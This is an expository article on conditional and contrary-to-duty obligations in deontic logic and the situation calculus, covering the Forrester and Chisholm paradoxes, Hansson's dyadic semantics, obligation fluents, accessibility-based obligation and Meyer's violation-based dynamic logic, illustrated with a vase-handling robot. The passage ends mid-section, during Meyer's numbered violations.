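# Conditional obligations over complex actions in the situation calculus, and how they can constrain an agent

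## Conditional obligation and the situation calculus: the background

Deontic logic studies reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. The situation calculus is a logic of action and change that artificial intelligence researchers use to work out what will be true after an agent acts. A household robot needs both. Its planner has to predict that picking up a vase leaves it in the gripper. Its owner may also want it to follow two rules. The first is that it ought not to touch the vase, and the second is that, if it has to move the vase, it ought to do so gently.

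The rule about gentleness is an awkward conditional obligation because it applies only when the robot has already violated the rule against touching. In 2020, Claßen and Delgrande, two computer scientists at Simon Fraser University, joined the two logics in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* by attaching such rules to whole courses of action. The vase example comes from their paper. The difficulty with the gentleness rule is much older, and it shows up first in the simplest logic of obligation.

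### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. The formula Op reads "it is obligatory that p" or "it ought to be that p". Permission (P) and prohibition (F) come from O by definition:

- Pp = ¬O¬p: p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory.
- Fp = ¬Pp: p is forbidden when it is not permissible, which amounts to O¬p.

Besides the tautologies of propositional logic and the rule of modus ponens (from p and p → q, infer q), the system has two axioms and one rule of its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets them out:

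- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is obligatory together with its negation, so obligations never conflict.
- Necessitation: whatever is a theorem of the logic is obligatory.

The arrow here is material implication, the weakest kind of "if". The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. This causes much of the trouble described below.

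O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of one or more acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory gets done. Op is true when p is true in all the acceptable worlds, Pp when p is true in at least one, and Fp when p is true in none. The agent's actual world need not be one of the acceptable worlds, so the logic can represent people breaking rules.

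The axioms imply that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, a principle philosophers call inheritance. If p → q is a theorem, then so is O(p → q) by necessitation, and so is Op → Oq by K. Critics of the principle include Alf Ross, who pointed out in 1941 that under it, anyone obligated to mail a letter is also obligated to mail it or burn it.

### Two puzzles about broken obligations

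A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that applies when someone breaks another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt a friend you should apologise, and if you return your books late you must pay a fine. Such rules are common in law and morality because people neglect their duties, and what they do next still matters. Two puzzles are the usual tests of whether a logic can handle contrary-to-duty obligations.

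Forrester's gentle murder, from 1984, has three sentences:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith does murder Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.

If m stands for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently", a natural translation is O¬m, m → Og, and m. The last two formulas imply Og. A gentle murder is a murder, so g → m, and Og → Om follows by inheritance. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones (Om). D then gives ¬O¬m, which contradicts O¬m, the rule against murder.

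The step from g to m needs a principle that propositional logic does not supply, since it treats g and m as unrelated letters. Robinson (2010), in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, therefore lists a principle for detaching adverbs among the assumptions that produce the contradiction, along with the two rules, the statement of fact and standard deontic logic. In an older puzzle, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, and inheritance seems to make the robbery obligatory. One can reply that only the helping falls under the "ought" and that the robbery is background. The same reply is not available for Forrester's paradox, because "gently" names no separate act that could be obligatory on its own. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) cites Forrester's own remark that this rules out a solution by scope.

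Moving the operator to the front of the conditional, as O(m → g), avoids the contradiction, but the gentleness rule then adds nothing to the prohibition on murder. Since ¬m → (m → g) is a tautology, O(m → g) already follows from O¬m by inheritance. So does O(m → ¬g), the rule that if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it brutally.

Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, from 1963, has four sentences, here in the version with a neighbour that Claßen and Delgrande use:

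1. You ought to help your neighbour.
2. If you help, you ought to tell your neighbour that you are coming.
3. If you do not help, you ought not to tell your neighbour that you are coming.
4. You do not help.

The situation is ordinary, the sentences do not contradict each other, and none of them seems to follow from the rest. A good translation should preserve this consistency and independence. Let h stand for helping and t for telling. "You ought to help" can only be translated as Oh, and "you do not help" as ¬h. Each of the two conditionals has two possible translations, depending on whether O covers the whole conditional or only its second half. None of the four resulting encodings preserves both consistency and independence.

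| "If you help, tell" | "If you do not help, do not tell" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | inconsistent |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | the rule against telling follows from Oh |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | the rule to tell follows from ¬h |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | both rules follow from the other two sentences |

The inconsistent encoding is the closest to the English. By axiom K, O(h → t) implies Oh → Ot, which together with Oh gives Ot. But ¬h → O¬t and ¬h give O¬t. By axiom D, Ot implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts O¬t.

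If O covers the whole rule against telling, the rule becomes vacuous for the same reason the gentleness rule did. The formula h → (¬h → ¬t) is a tautology, because a material implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. By inheritance, Oh → O(¬h → ¬t). So anyone who accepts that you ought to help must also accept O(¬h → ¬t) and, by the same reasoning, O(¬h → t), which means the translation doesn't distinguish telling from not telling when you stay at home.

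If O covers only the second half of the rule to tell, the problem comes from the fact that you stay at home, ¬h. By propositional logic, ¬h implies both h → Ot and h → O¬t. Staying at home is therefore enough to make it true both that you ought to tell if you help and that you ought not to tell if you help.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons against keeping the inconsistent encoding and dropping axiom D on the ground that real moral conflicts exist. The encoding would still yield Ot and O¬t, a dilemma that the English sentences do not contain. Moreover, t → (¬t → r) is a tautology for any r, so necessitation and K would turn this single conflict into Or, making everything both obligatory and forbidden.

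Even a consistent encoding has a further defect. The formulas Oh, ¬h → O¬t and ¬h together entail O(h ∧ ¬t), an obligation to help and not to tell, although the people who set out the rules wanted anyone who helps to tell as well. Philosophers call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who breaks a promise is obliged both to keep it and to apologise for not having kept it.

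### Obligation with two places

Acceptable worlds come in one grade only. Either a world is acceptable or it is not, and the worlds in which Smith murders Jones gently fall in with those in which he murders him brutally. A contrary-to-duty rule needs a comparison among the bad worlds. Bengt Hansson supplied one in 1969, with related work by Sven Danielsson the year before. As Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, recounts, the idea is to order all worlds from better to worse and to make conditional obligation a basic notion with two places. O(q/p) reads "given p, it ought to be that q", and its truth condition is this:

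O(q/p) is true when every one of the best worlds in which p is true is a world in which q is true.

The unconditional Oq is the special case O(q/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, and it means that q is true in the best worlds overall. The two-place operator cannot be defined by combining a one-place O with a conditional arrow.

Claßen and Delgrande call such obligations dyadic because they have two places, one for what ought to be done and one for the condition under which it ought to be done. An obligation that one agent owes to another also involves two parties, but that is a directed obligation, which is covered in its own section.

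Chisholm's sentences become O(h/⊤), O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h. Parent gives a model with four worlds. In the best world you help and tell, and in the worst you tell but do not help. The world where you help without telling and the world where you do neither rank between them. O(h/⊤) is true because you help in the best world. O(t/h) is true because you tell in the best world where you help. O(¬t/¬h) is true because you do not tell in the better of the two worlds where you do not help. All four sentences are true in each of the worlds where you do not help, so the set is consistent.

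The four sentences are also independent, since each can be false while the other three are true. If we swap the two worlds in which you do not help, only O(¬t/¬h) is false. If we rank helping without telling highest, with helping and telling just below it, only O(t/h) is false. If we rank the world with neither help nor telling highest, only O(h/⊤) is false. If we keep the original order but take one of the worlds with help as the actual one, only ¬h is false.

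Three worlds are enough to model Forrester's sentences, ranked from best to worst: no murder, a gentle murder, and a brutal murder. O(¬m/⊤) and O(g/m) are both true, m may be true as well, and murder is not obligatory. O(m/m), "given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones", is also true, because the best murder-worlds are trivially murder-worlds. This sounds bad in English but is harmless, since it implies no unconditional duty to murder.

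The remedy works because two familiar inferences fail. *Factual detachment* is the inference from p and O(q/p) to Oq. It fails in the four-world model, where you do not help and, given that you do not help, you ought not to tell, but O¬t is false because you tell in the best world. *Strengthening the antecedent* is the inference from O(q/p) to O(q/p ∧ r). It also fails in this model, where Ot is true but O(t/¬h) is false. A conditional obligation is therefore defeasible, meaning that it may no longer hold when more circumstances are added to its condition.

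Deontic logicians disagree about whether factual detachment should fail. Its rival is *deontic detachment*, the inference from Op and O(q/p) to Oq. Hansson's ordering supports this inference because, if all the best worlds are p-worlds, then the best p-worlds are the best worlds. Accepting both kinds of detachment without restriction brings back the conflict over telling. Those who favour factual detachment hold that a person who is not going to help needs guidance for the world as it is, and that O(t/h) describes only an ideal. Forrester's case counts against them. If Smith will murder Jones tomorrow but could refrain, factual detachment implies that Smith is obligated today to murder Jones gently, which he ought not to do.

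Those who side with Hansson face a different objection, that a conditional obligation seems useless if it never yields an instruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them accept a restricted form of factual detachment, in which O(q/p) yields Oq once p is settled, meaning that the agent can no longer avoid it. The robot then ought to handle the vase gently once it can no longer avoid moving it, not merely because it is going to move it. This reading seems more sensible for an agent that is still choosing what to do.

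A "best" world can mean one that is at least as good as every other world, or one that no other world is strictly better than. These definitions can differ when some worlds are incomparable, but they coincide when any two worlds can be compared. Claßen and Delgrande rank the situations an agent can reach instead of possible worlds, and any two of those situations can be compared.

### What ought to be and what ought to be done

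So far p and q have been sentences about how things are. An obligation about how things are, such as "There ought to be no broken vases in the house", is called an ought-to-be. It mentions no agent or act. "The robot ought to put the vase down" is an ought-to-do. An old proposal, the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, treats an ought-to-do as a kind of ought-to-be. On this view, an agent ought to do something when it ought to be that the agent does it.

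John Horty's gambling example is the best-known objection. An agent with five dollars can keep them, or gamble and either win five more or lose everything. If more money is better, the best worlds are those in which the agent wins, and in all of these the agent gambles. So it ought to be that the agent gambles. Yet nobody would conclude, without knowing the odds, that the agent ought to gamble, because the agent can choose to bet but not to win. The objection is not decisive, since critics have replied that it may not apply to other readings of O and that similar cases arise without an agent.

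Earlier work that brought obligations into the situation calculus attached them to states, such as a vehicle's being in an intersection. Claßen and Delgrande attach them to actions. This change does not by itself solve Chisholm's puzzle, which can arise where nobody does anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* repeats a variant by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot: there ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be signs; and there are dogs. Distinguishing times does not solve the puzzle in general either. The dogs and the signs are there at the same time, and in Chisholm's example a helpful neighbour would normally telephone before setting out, so the duty to tell falls due before the duty to help. An account based on actions still needs conditional obligations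 with two places.

### The situation calculus

John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in the 1960s, and Raymond Reiter gave it the form that most researchers now use. It is a dialect of first-order logic whose three sorts are actions, situations and objects.

Take a robot that looks after a room with one vase on a shelf. It has four kinds of action: pickup(x), putdown(x), drop(x) and dust(x). The constant S0 stands for the initial situation, before the robot has done anything. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. So do(pickup(vase), S0) is the situation after the robot has picked up the vase, and

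do(putdown(vase), do(pickup(vase), S0))

is the situation after it has then put the vase down. Such terms read from the inside out.

A situation in this sense is the sequence of actions performed so far. If the robot picks up the vase and puts it back where it was, the room may look as it did at the start, but the robot is in a different situation from S0. This is convenient for obligations that depend on what the robot has done, such as whether it has touched the vase, because the situation term contains those actions.

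Properties that change from one situation to the next are fluents. A fluent takes a situation as its last argument: Holding(x, s) means that the robot is holding x in situation s, and Dusty(x, s) that x is dusty in s. For each fluent a *successor state axiom* fixes its value after any action whatever, in terms of that action and the situation before it. For Holding it can be

Holding(x, do(a, s)) ≡ a = pickup(x) ∨ (Holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ putdown(x) ∧ a ≠ drop(x)).

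In words, the robot is holding x after doing action a if and only if a was picking x up, or the robot was already holding x and a was neither putting x down nor dropping it.

The second half of the axiom deals with the frame problem, an old difficulty. Although it is easy to write down what an action changes, it is tedious to write down everything it leaves alone. Suppose the robot picks up the vase and then dusts the shelf. The first half of the axiom does not apply to the dusting, because dusting the shelf is not picking up the vase. But the robot was holding the vase just before, and dusting the shelf is neither putting the vase down nor dropping it, so Holding(vase) remains true without a separate axiom about dusting and holding.

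A *basic action theory* collects the axioms for a domain. In Claßen and Delgrande's version it has four parts:

- the initial theory, which describes S0, for example that the robot is holding nothing and that the vase is the only dusty thing;
- the successor state axioms, one for each fluent;
- the foundational axioms, by which do(a1, s1) and do(a2, s2) are the same situation only if a1 = a2 and s1 = s2, and which define when one history is an initial part of another;
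- unique names axioms for actions, by which, for instance, drop(vase) and putdown(vase) are different actions.

Most versions also include precondition axioms. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*, write these with a predicate Poss(a, s), which is true when action a is possible in s. In their world of toy blocks, a gripper can pick up a block only if the gripper is empty and no other block sits on top of that block. Claßen and Delgrande leave preconditions out for simplicity, so every action is always possible in their formulas. The vase example also leaves them out.

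### Golog and the definition of Do

Rules about a robot's behavior often concern more than a single action. In 1997, Hector Levesque and colleagues built Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus that combines single actions into programs. Researchers have used it to control mobile robots. A Golog program is a *complex action*, and it can describe several courses of action by leaving choices open.

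The meaning of a program δ lies in the formula Do(δ, s, s′), which is true when some successful execution of δ starts in situation s and ends in situation s′. The definition has one clause for each way of building a program:

| Program | Reading | Do(program, s, s′) is short for |
|---|---|---|
| α | do the single action α | s′ = do(α, s) |
| φ? | test that φ is true now | φ[s] ∧ s = s′ |
| δ1; δ2 | do δ1, then δ2 | ∃s″. Do(δ1, s, s″) ∧ Do(δ2, s″, s′) |
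| δ1 + δ2 | do either δ1 or δ2 | Do(δ1, s, s′) ∨ Do(δ2, s, s′) |
| πv.δ | pick some value for v and do δ with it | ∃v. Do(δ, s, s′) |

A single action adds one step to the history, while a test adds none. In a test, φ is a condition with its situation left out, and φ[s] is the same condition with s put back in. If the condition is true in s, execution continues from s. If it is false, no s′ satisfies the clause and that line of execution fails. In a sequence, δ1 ends and δ2 begins in an intermediate situation, s″. Choice is logical "or", and pick is "there is". Both leave open what the agent does, without involving chance, and Do is true of every way of making these choices that leads to a successful end.

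Full Golog also has iteration, δ*, which repeats a program zero or more times. Claßen and Delgrande omit it, again for simplicity.

The following program uses all five constructs:

πx. (Dusty(x)?; pickup(x); (putdown(x) + drop(x)))

In the program δ, the robot chooses a dusty object, lifts it, and then either puts it down or drops it. Expanding Do(δ, S0, s′) from the outside in gives the situations s′ that the program can reach from S0.

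1. The pick clause asks for some object x for which the rest of the program has an execution from S0 to s′.
2. The sequence clause asks for a situation s1 in which the test ends and the remainder begins. By the test clause, Dusty(x, S0) must be true and s1 must be S0. The vase is the only dusty thing in S0, so x is the vase.
3. The sequence clause applies again and asks for a situation s2 after the lifting. By the clause for single actions, s2 = do(pickup(vase), S0).
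4. The choice clause leaves two possibilities: s′ = do(putdown(vase), s2) or s′ = do(drop(vase), s2).

So Do(δ, S0, s′) is true of exactly two situations:

- do(putdown(vase), do(pickup(vase), S0))
- do(drop(vase), do(pickup(vase), S0))

Fully unfolding Do replaces the program with a formula about actions and situations. Do is in this sense a macro, an abbreviation for longer formulas, and ordinary reasoning in the situation calculus is enough to handle it. But because programs are not objects in the logic, no formula can begin "for every program". Fang and colleagues explain that a later definition represents programs as terms and follows their execution one step at a time, which allows such statements as well as programs that run side by side. For plain Golog programs, the two definitions give the same results.

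By the successor state axiom, Holding(vase) is false in both final situations, so both satisfy the goal of having an empty gripper equally well. Their histories differ in the last action, and a rule can refer to that difference. But nothing in the basic action theory or the definition of Do makes putting the vase down better than dropping it.

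## Obligations as facts about states that actions create and end

The simplest way to add obligations to a basic action theory is to treat them as fluents. A robot's actions change what it ought to do, just as they change whether it is holding a vase. If you borrow a book, you acquire a duty to return it. The duty persists while you cook or sleep, and it ends when you return the book. An obligation therefore needs a successor state axiom, like any other fluent.

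The main advantage of treating obligations as facts about states is a solution to the frame problem. Demolombe and Herzig (2004), in *Obligation Change in Dependence Logic and Situation Calculus*, observed that obligations also have a frame problem, since someone has to specify which obligations an action leaves unchanged. They found the general solutions attractive in theory but awkward in practice, so they considered only simple obligations, which require a single fluent to be true or to be false. It is feasible to list every action and circumstance that can change such an obligation, and anything not on the list leaves it unchanged.

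### Obligation fluents

The borrower's duty can then have an axiom of the same shape as the one for holding a vase:

OughtReturn(x, do(a, s)) ≡ a = borrow(x) ∨ (OughtReturn(x, s) ∧ a ≠ return(x)).

You ought to return x after action a if and only if a was borrowing x, or the obligation already held and a was not returning x. OughtReturn, which represents this obligation, is an ordinary predicate, and the axioms of standard deontic logic do not apply to it.

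This turns out to matter for Chisholm's puzzle about the neighbour. Demolombe and Pozos-Parra (2005), in *The Chisholm Paradox and the Situation Calculus*, proposed obligation fluents with successor state axioms as an alternative to modal logic that avoids the paradox. They also expected that existing methods of automated reasoning would make the approach tractable to implement. A small example shows why fluents help. Let the possible actions include agreeing to help, refusing, telling and helping, and let OughtHelp be true in S0 and the other two obligations false:

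- OughtHelp(do(a, s)) ≡ OughtHelp(s) ∧ a ≠ help
- OughtTell(do(a, s)) ≡ a = agree ∨ (OughtTell(s) ∧ a ≠ tell ∧ a ≠ refuse)
- OughtNotTell(do(a, s)) ≡ a = refuse ∨ (OughtNotTell(s) ∧ a ≠ agree)

After you refuse, OughtHelp and OughtNotTell are true and OughtTell is false, which is consistent. In standard deontic logic, the contradiction arose because we could use axiom K to derive a duty to tell from the duty to help and the rule "if you help, tell". Here, OughtTell becomes true only when you agree to help. The rules are also independent, because we could change any one of the three axioms without changing the others.

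This approach has drawbacks. Obligation fluents have no logical connection with each other, so a duty to be in the kitchen does not imply a duty to be in the house unless someone adds an axiom for it. Only the careful wording of the axioms above keeps OughtTell and OughtNotTell from being true together. Each condition also needs an action to trigger it. Chisholm's fourth sentence, "you do not help", describes an omission. Someone who stays at home performs no particular action at the moment of not helping, so the example needed an action of refusing.

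After refusing to help, an agent still has a duty to help, as well as a duty not to tell. These are the two duties that give rise to the pragmatic oddity. The single obligation "help and do not tell" no longer follows, but an agent that tries to fulfil all its duties will still aim to do both. We could let refusing end the duty to help, but then an agent could escape the duty by refusing.

### Red lights and traffic jams

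In their later paper *Integrating State Constraints and Obligations in Situation Calculus*, Demolombe and Pozos Parra (2009) assume that the agent complies with its obligations. They give the example of a bus driver at an intersection. The driver must stop for a traffic jam because two vehicles cannot be in the same place at once. The driver must also stop at a red light, but only because of a social convention, which it is physically possible to violate.

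The method for physical constraints starts from the ordinary successor state axiom, which lists the direct effects of actions, and adds the indirect effects. Suppose the constraint is that F is true whenever G is. The method then adds every action that makes G true to the actions that make F true. In the resulting axiom, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, directly or indirectly, or F was already true and the action did not make it false in either way.

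The driver acts on what it has sensed, so Demolombe and Pozos Parra also apply the method to beliefs. For each fluent F, they introduce one fluent for "the agent believes F" and another for "the agent believes not-F". Like OughtReturn, these are not modal operators. They argue that if the agent has decided to respect social conventions, its belief axioms can include obligations in much the same way as they include physical laws.

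This design is reasonable for a bus, but it removes contrary-to-duty obligations from the agent's own reasoning. An agent that treats a red light like a traffic jam never has to consider what it should do after running the light. Similarly, the rule that the robot should move the vase gently, if it moves it at all, would never apply.

### Obligation as truth in the accessible situations

Demolombe's 2004 work, some of it with Herzig, also included a version closer to possible-worlds semantics. According to *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), this version ranks the alternatives to a situation by their ideality, or how well they satisfy the norms. A sentence is obligatory when it is true in all the most ideal alternatives. A successor state axiom specifies how actions change the alternatives.

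Kalala and colleagues, who work at the University of Ottawa, remove the ranking and keep a plain relation between situations. They write O(s′, s) for "s′ is deontically accessible from s". (The letter O now names a relation and no longer means "it ought to be that".) Obligation is an abbreviation:

Oblg(φ, s) stands for ∀s′. O(s′, s) → φ[s′].

φ is obligatory in s when φ is true in every situation accessible from s. This is the truth condition of standard deontic logic with situations in place of worlds.

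Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque formalised knowledge in the same way in 1993, using a relation that links a situation to those that are possible as far as the agent knows. Kalala and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition does not by itself distinguish obligation from knowledge. The difference has to come from conditions on the relation among initial situations. One condition, seriality, requires every initial situation to have at least one accessible situation, which rules out conflicting obligations. Another, secondary reflexivity, requires each accessible situation to be accessible from itself, so that every obligation that exists there is also met there.

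Actions change obligations by changing which situations are accessible. The paper sorts actions into three kinds:

| Kind of action | Example | Situations accessible after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | moving to a door | those that result from doing the same action in a previously accessible situation |
| Releasing | notifying the manager | the same, but only those in which the condition that the duty required is false |
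| Producing | unlocking a door | those that result from a previously accessible situation by any action after which the required condition is true |

The rule for actions that produce obligations is the least obvious. When the agent unlocks a door, the accessible situations become ones in which it instead did something that left the door locked. The door is locked in all of them, so it is obligatory that the door be locked. The formula for this obligation does not refer to the future, although it is meant to express a duty to lock the door later.

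### The door example

In the paper's running example, an agent starts in S0 with no obligations, and door D is locked. Each action's second argument is the time when the action occurs.

1. The agent performs moveTo(D, 20). It is now at the door and, according to the paper, has no new obligation.
2. It performs unlock(D, 30). The door is open, and Oblg(locked(D)) becomes true.
3. It performs lock(D, 40). This ends the duty to lock the door and creates a duty to notify a manager, which the paper writes as ∃m. Oblg(notifiedManager = m). In words, there is some particular person whom the agent ought to notify.
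4. It performs notify(M, 50), which ends the duty to notify.

The example works only if unlocking makes locked(D) false. The paper's successor state axiom for this fluent omits that effect, but it is easy to add.

The paper's correctness theorem has three parts, for a fluent F that some action makes obligatory:

- *Creation.* After the action that produces the duty, F is obligatory.
- *Stoppage.* If F is obligatory in s and true after action α, then F is no longer obligatory after α.
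- *Persistence.* If F is obligatory in s and not true after α, then F is still obligatory after α.

The paper proves only stoppage. It omits the proof of creation for lack of space and the proof of persistence as similar to the one for stoppage. Creation is easy to check because, after a producing action, each accessible situation results from an action that makes F true or leaves it true, so F is true in all of them.

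The other two parts are less secure. The paper combines the rules for the three kinds of action into one long axiom, in which the clause for producing actions is a set of material conditionals, such as "if a is unlocking, then ...". Each conditional is true whenever a is some other action. So after a neutral action, the axiom also makes accessible every situation that the agent could reach in one step from a previously accessible one. In some of these situations, the agent has just pressed the button that unlocks the door. The duty to lock the door would therefore lapse when the agent moved, although duties should persist through neutral actions. We can repair this by restricting the clause to actions that do produce duties.

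This repair leaves another problem with stoppage unsolved. Suppose the agent ought to notify M and does so. By the rule for releasing actions, the accessible situations are now those in which the agent has performed notify(M, 50) and M has not been notified. No such situations exist, so every sentence is trivially true in every accessible situation. Everything therefore becomes obligatory, including both that the door be locked and that it not be locked. The proof of stoppage assumes, without proving, that some situation is accessible. It also assumes that the action creates no new duty, so it does not cover step 3, where locking the door ends one duty and creates another.

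The rule for neutral actions also makes an action's effects obligatory, a property carried over from knowledge that does not suit obligation. An agent that moves to the door knows afterwards that it is there, because it has moved to the door in every situation it considers possible. With Oblg in place of knowledge, the same reasoning makes it obligatory to be at the door. Likewise, if a robot dropped a vase, it would become obligatory for the vase to have been dropped.

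These seem to be faults in one way of formalising the idea and not in the idea itself. With obligation fluents the door example needs only two axioms:

- OughtLock(d, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃t. a = unlock(d, t) ∨ (OughtLock(d, s) ∧ ¬∃t. a = lock(d, t))
- OughtNotify(do(a, s)) ≡ ∃d, t. a = lock(d, t) ∨ (OughtNotify(s) ∧ ¬∃m, t. a = notify(m, t))

These axioms directly specify when an obligation is created, when it ends and when it persists. The accessibility relation also connects obligations logically, which separate fluents do not, but standard deontic logic ran into difficulty with this connection.

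### Regression to the initial situation

A planning agent needs to know what it will be obliged to do after a sequence of actions it has not yet performed. The usual tool for this in the situation calculus is *regression*, developed by Raymond Reiter. It replaces a fluent after an action with the right-hand side of its successor state axiom, and repeats this until the only situation left is S0.

The axiom for Holding lets us determine whether the robot will be holding the vase after picking it up and then dusting the shelf. It reduces this question first to whether the robot is holding the vase just after picking it up, and then to whether pickup(vase) = pickup(vase), which is true.

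Kalala and colleagues extend regression to obligations. An obligation in S0 stays as it is. For a neutral action, the basic rule is to regress the obligatory sentence through the action and then ask whether the result was obligatory one situation earlier. For a producing action the rule introduces another action, a′, to stand for what the agent does in the accessible situations. The paper regresses the duty to lock the door, after unlocking it in S0, to

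∃a′. Oblg(locked(D) → locked(D) after a′, S0),

where "locked(D) after a′" is short for the right-hand side of the axiom for locked. This is true, since we can let a′ be the action of locking the door. If the extension works, an agent can answer any question about its future duties from a description of S0, the unique names axioms and the conditions on O. The paper states this as a theorem and outlines a proof.

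The quantifier in the rule for producing actions looks wrong, however. The accessible situations result from *every* action after which the door is locked, and the rule requires only that *some* action fit. Suppose we ask whether the agent, having unlocked D, ought to be at a different door. Moving to that door is an action after which the agent is there, so the rule gives the answer yes. The definition of Oblg leads instead to the following formula, for any sentence W:

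∀a′. Oblg(locked(D) after a′ → W after a′, S0).

If W is locked(D), this is a tautology, as it should be. If W is "the agent is at the other door", this is false in any ordinary setup, because the agent could lock D without going anywhere.

Reiter's original method applies to obligation fluents without special rules. To find out whether OughtLock is true after a sequence of actions, one regresses it exactly as one would Holding.

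### What happens when the agent breaks a duty

This approach can represent duties that arise from the agent's actions, last through unrelated actions and end when the agent fulfils them, without needing a separate axiom for every pair of an action and a duty. Kalala and colleagues have legal contracts in mind, including smart contracts, which are contracts implemented as programs. Many contractual duties arise, last and end in this way, although Oblg does not specify who owes a duty or to whom.

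The theorem's stoppage clause suits errands, which are over once they are done, but not standing prohibitions. Under the clause, a duty ends after any action that leaves the required condition true. If the vase ought to be untouched, for example, the first action that leaves it alone would end the obligation.

Broken duties are a more serious difficulty. Oblg requires truth in all accessible situations, so it satisfies inheritance and axiom K, and seriality gives it axiom D. The puzzles of standard deontic logic therefore return whenever the sentences concern the same situation. Suppose that in s the robot has moved a vase it ought not to have moved, and a rule requires that, if it has moved the vase, it ought to have done so gently. This leads to the same contradiction as Forrester's gentle murder.

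One could reply that the duties belong to different situations, but this works only for duties that can be fulfilled after the offence. Before the move, the robot ought to leave the vase alone. The move violates that duty, and a different duty applies afterwards. This account suits fines and apologies, provided that some axiom ends the original duty or the two duties are compatible. If moving the vase creates the duty to move it gently, however, that duty first exists in the situation after the move, when the robot can no longer fulfil it. Chisholm's example has a similar problem, since the neighbour needs to hear that you are coming before you arrive.

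The ranking that Kalala and colleagues removed might have helped here. Hansson's solution was to compare the worlds in which something has already gone wrong, and levels of ideality are a natural basis for that comparison. Demolombe's definition used only the highest level, so it did not make this comparison either, but a conditional operator could have used the lower levels. A relation that only separates accessible situations from inaccessible ones provides no levels to compare.

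Oblg also applies to states, such as a door being locked, whereas Claßen and Delgrande observe that deontic assertions generally refer to actions. The difference matters because a robot obliged to have an empty gripper could comply either by putting the vase down or by dropping it. To forbid dropping it, one can add a fluent that records whether the robot has ever dropped the vase and make it obligatory for this fluent to be false. A rule about a longer course of action would need more such fluents to track the agent's progress. This seems workable for a few rules but laborious for many.

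Kalala and colleagues express obligations directly in the situation calculus, so they do not have to compile a set of constraints into the action theory. They see this as an advantage over Claßen and Delgrande's approach. They leave broken duties to future work, in which they intend to add predicates that mark the violation of a primary obligation, and secondary obligations that such a violation triggers. An agent that left a door unlocked might then acquire a duty to report it. This should handle duties of repair, but it should not handle the gentleness rule if the predicate becomes true only after the robot has moved the vase, since by then the robot has already moved it gently or not.

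## Obligations as avoiding a violation, and what it means not to do a complex action

Kalala and colleagues plan to add violation predicates, which are the foundation of an older kind of logic. In 1958, Alan Ross Anderson proposed a sentence V that is true when something bad has happened, such as a breach of a norm. He used it to reduce obligation to necessity by defining p as obligatory when, necessarily, V is true if p is false. Thirty years later, the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer applied the same reduction to actions. In Meyer's logic, an obligation follows from what the agent's actions lead to, so it doesn't have to be updated as a separate fact after each action.

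### Meyer's definitions

Meyer's system, PDeL, is a version of dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every way of performing the action α. Meyer defines prohibition, permission and obligation from this and V:

- Fα = [α]V: α is forbidden when every way of doing it leads to a violation.
- Pα = ¬Fα: α is permitted when at least one way of doing it does not lead to a violation.
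- Oα = F(not-α) = [not-α]V: α is obligatory when not doing it is forbidden.

If the robot ought not to touch the vase, V is true after it touches the vase. If it ought to dust the shelf, V is true after anything it does instead.

In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum wanted such a logic for databases. A library's system cannot prevent a borrower from keeping a book too long, so it must be able to record the breach and work out what follows from it. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum give each such duty its own violation sentence. When the sentence for an unreturned book is true, the borrower has a duty to pay two dollars.

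Several puzzles of standard deontic logic disappear. Axiom D fails because doing α and not doing α may both lead to a violation, so the logic can represent conflicting duties. Many problematic formulas are no longer well formed, since O now applies to actions rather than sentences. Ross's puzzle remains, however, because an obligation to mail a letter still implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Anyone who does neither has not mailed the letter, and under the original obligation that leads to a violation. Meyer and his co-authors regard this implication as harmless once one reads the formula literally.

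The logic also has laws for sequences, written as in Golog:

- F(α; β) ≡ [α]Fβ: a sequence is forbidden if and only if, after its first part, its second part is forbidden.
- O(α; β) ≡ Oα ∧ [α]Oβ: a sequence is obligatory if and only if its first part is obligatory and, after that part, its second part is obligatory.

The law for prohibition follows directly from the definitions. The law for obligation also depends on what it means not to do a sequence.

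### Numbered violations

A single V cannot express the rule that a murderer ought to be gentle. Let m be the action of murdering and g the action of being gentle, and let × join two actions that the agent performs together. The prohibition on murder is Fm, and the rule about gentleness becomes F(m × not-g), a prohibition on murdering without being gentle. But if every murder leads to V, then every murder without gentleness does too, so the second prohibition already follows from the first. The translation O(m → g) in standard deontic logic has the same defect.

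Meyer's solution is to number the violations and write Fi and Oi for prohibitions and obligations defined with Vi:

- F1 m: murdering leads to V1.
- F2(m × not-g): murdering without being gentle leads to V2.

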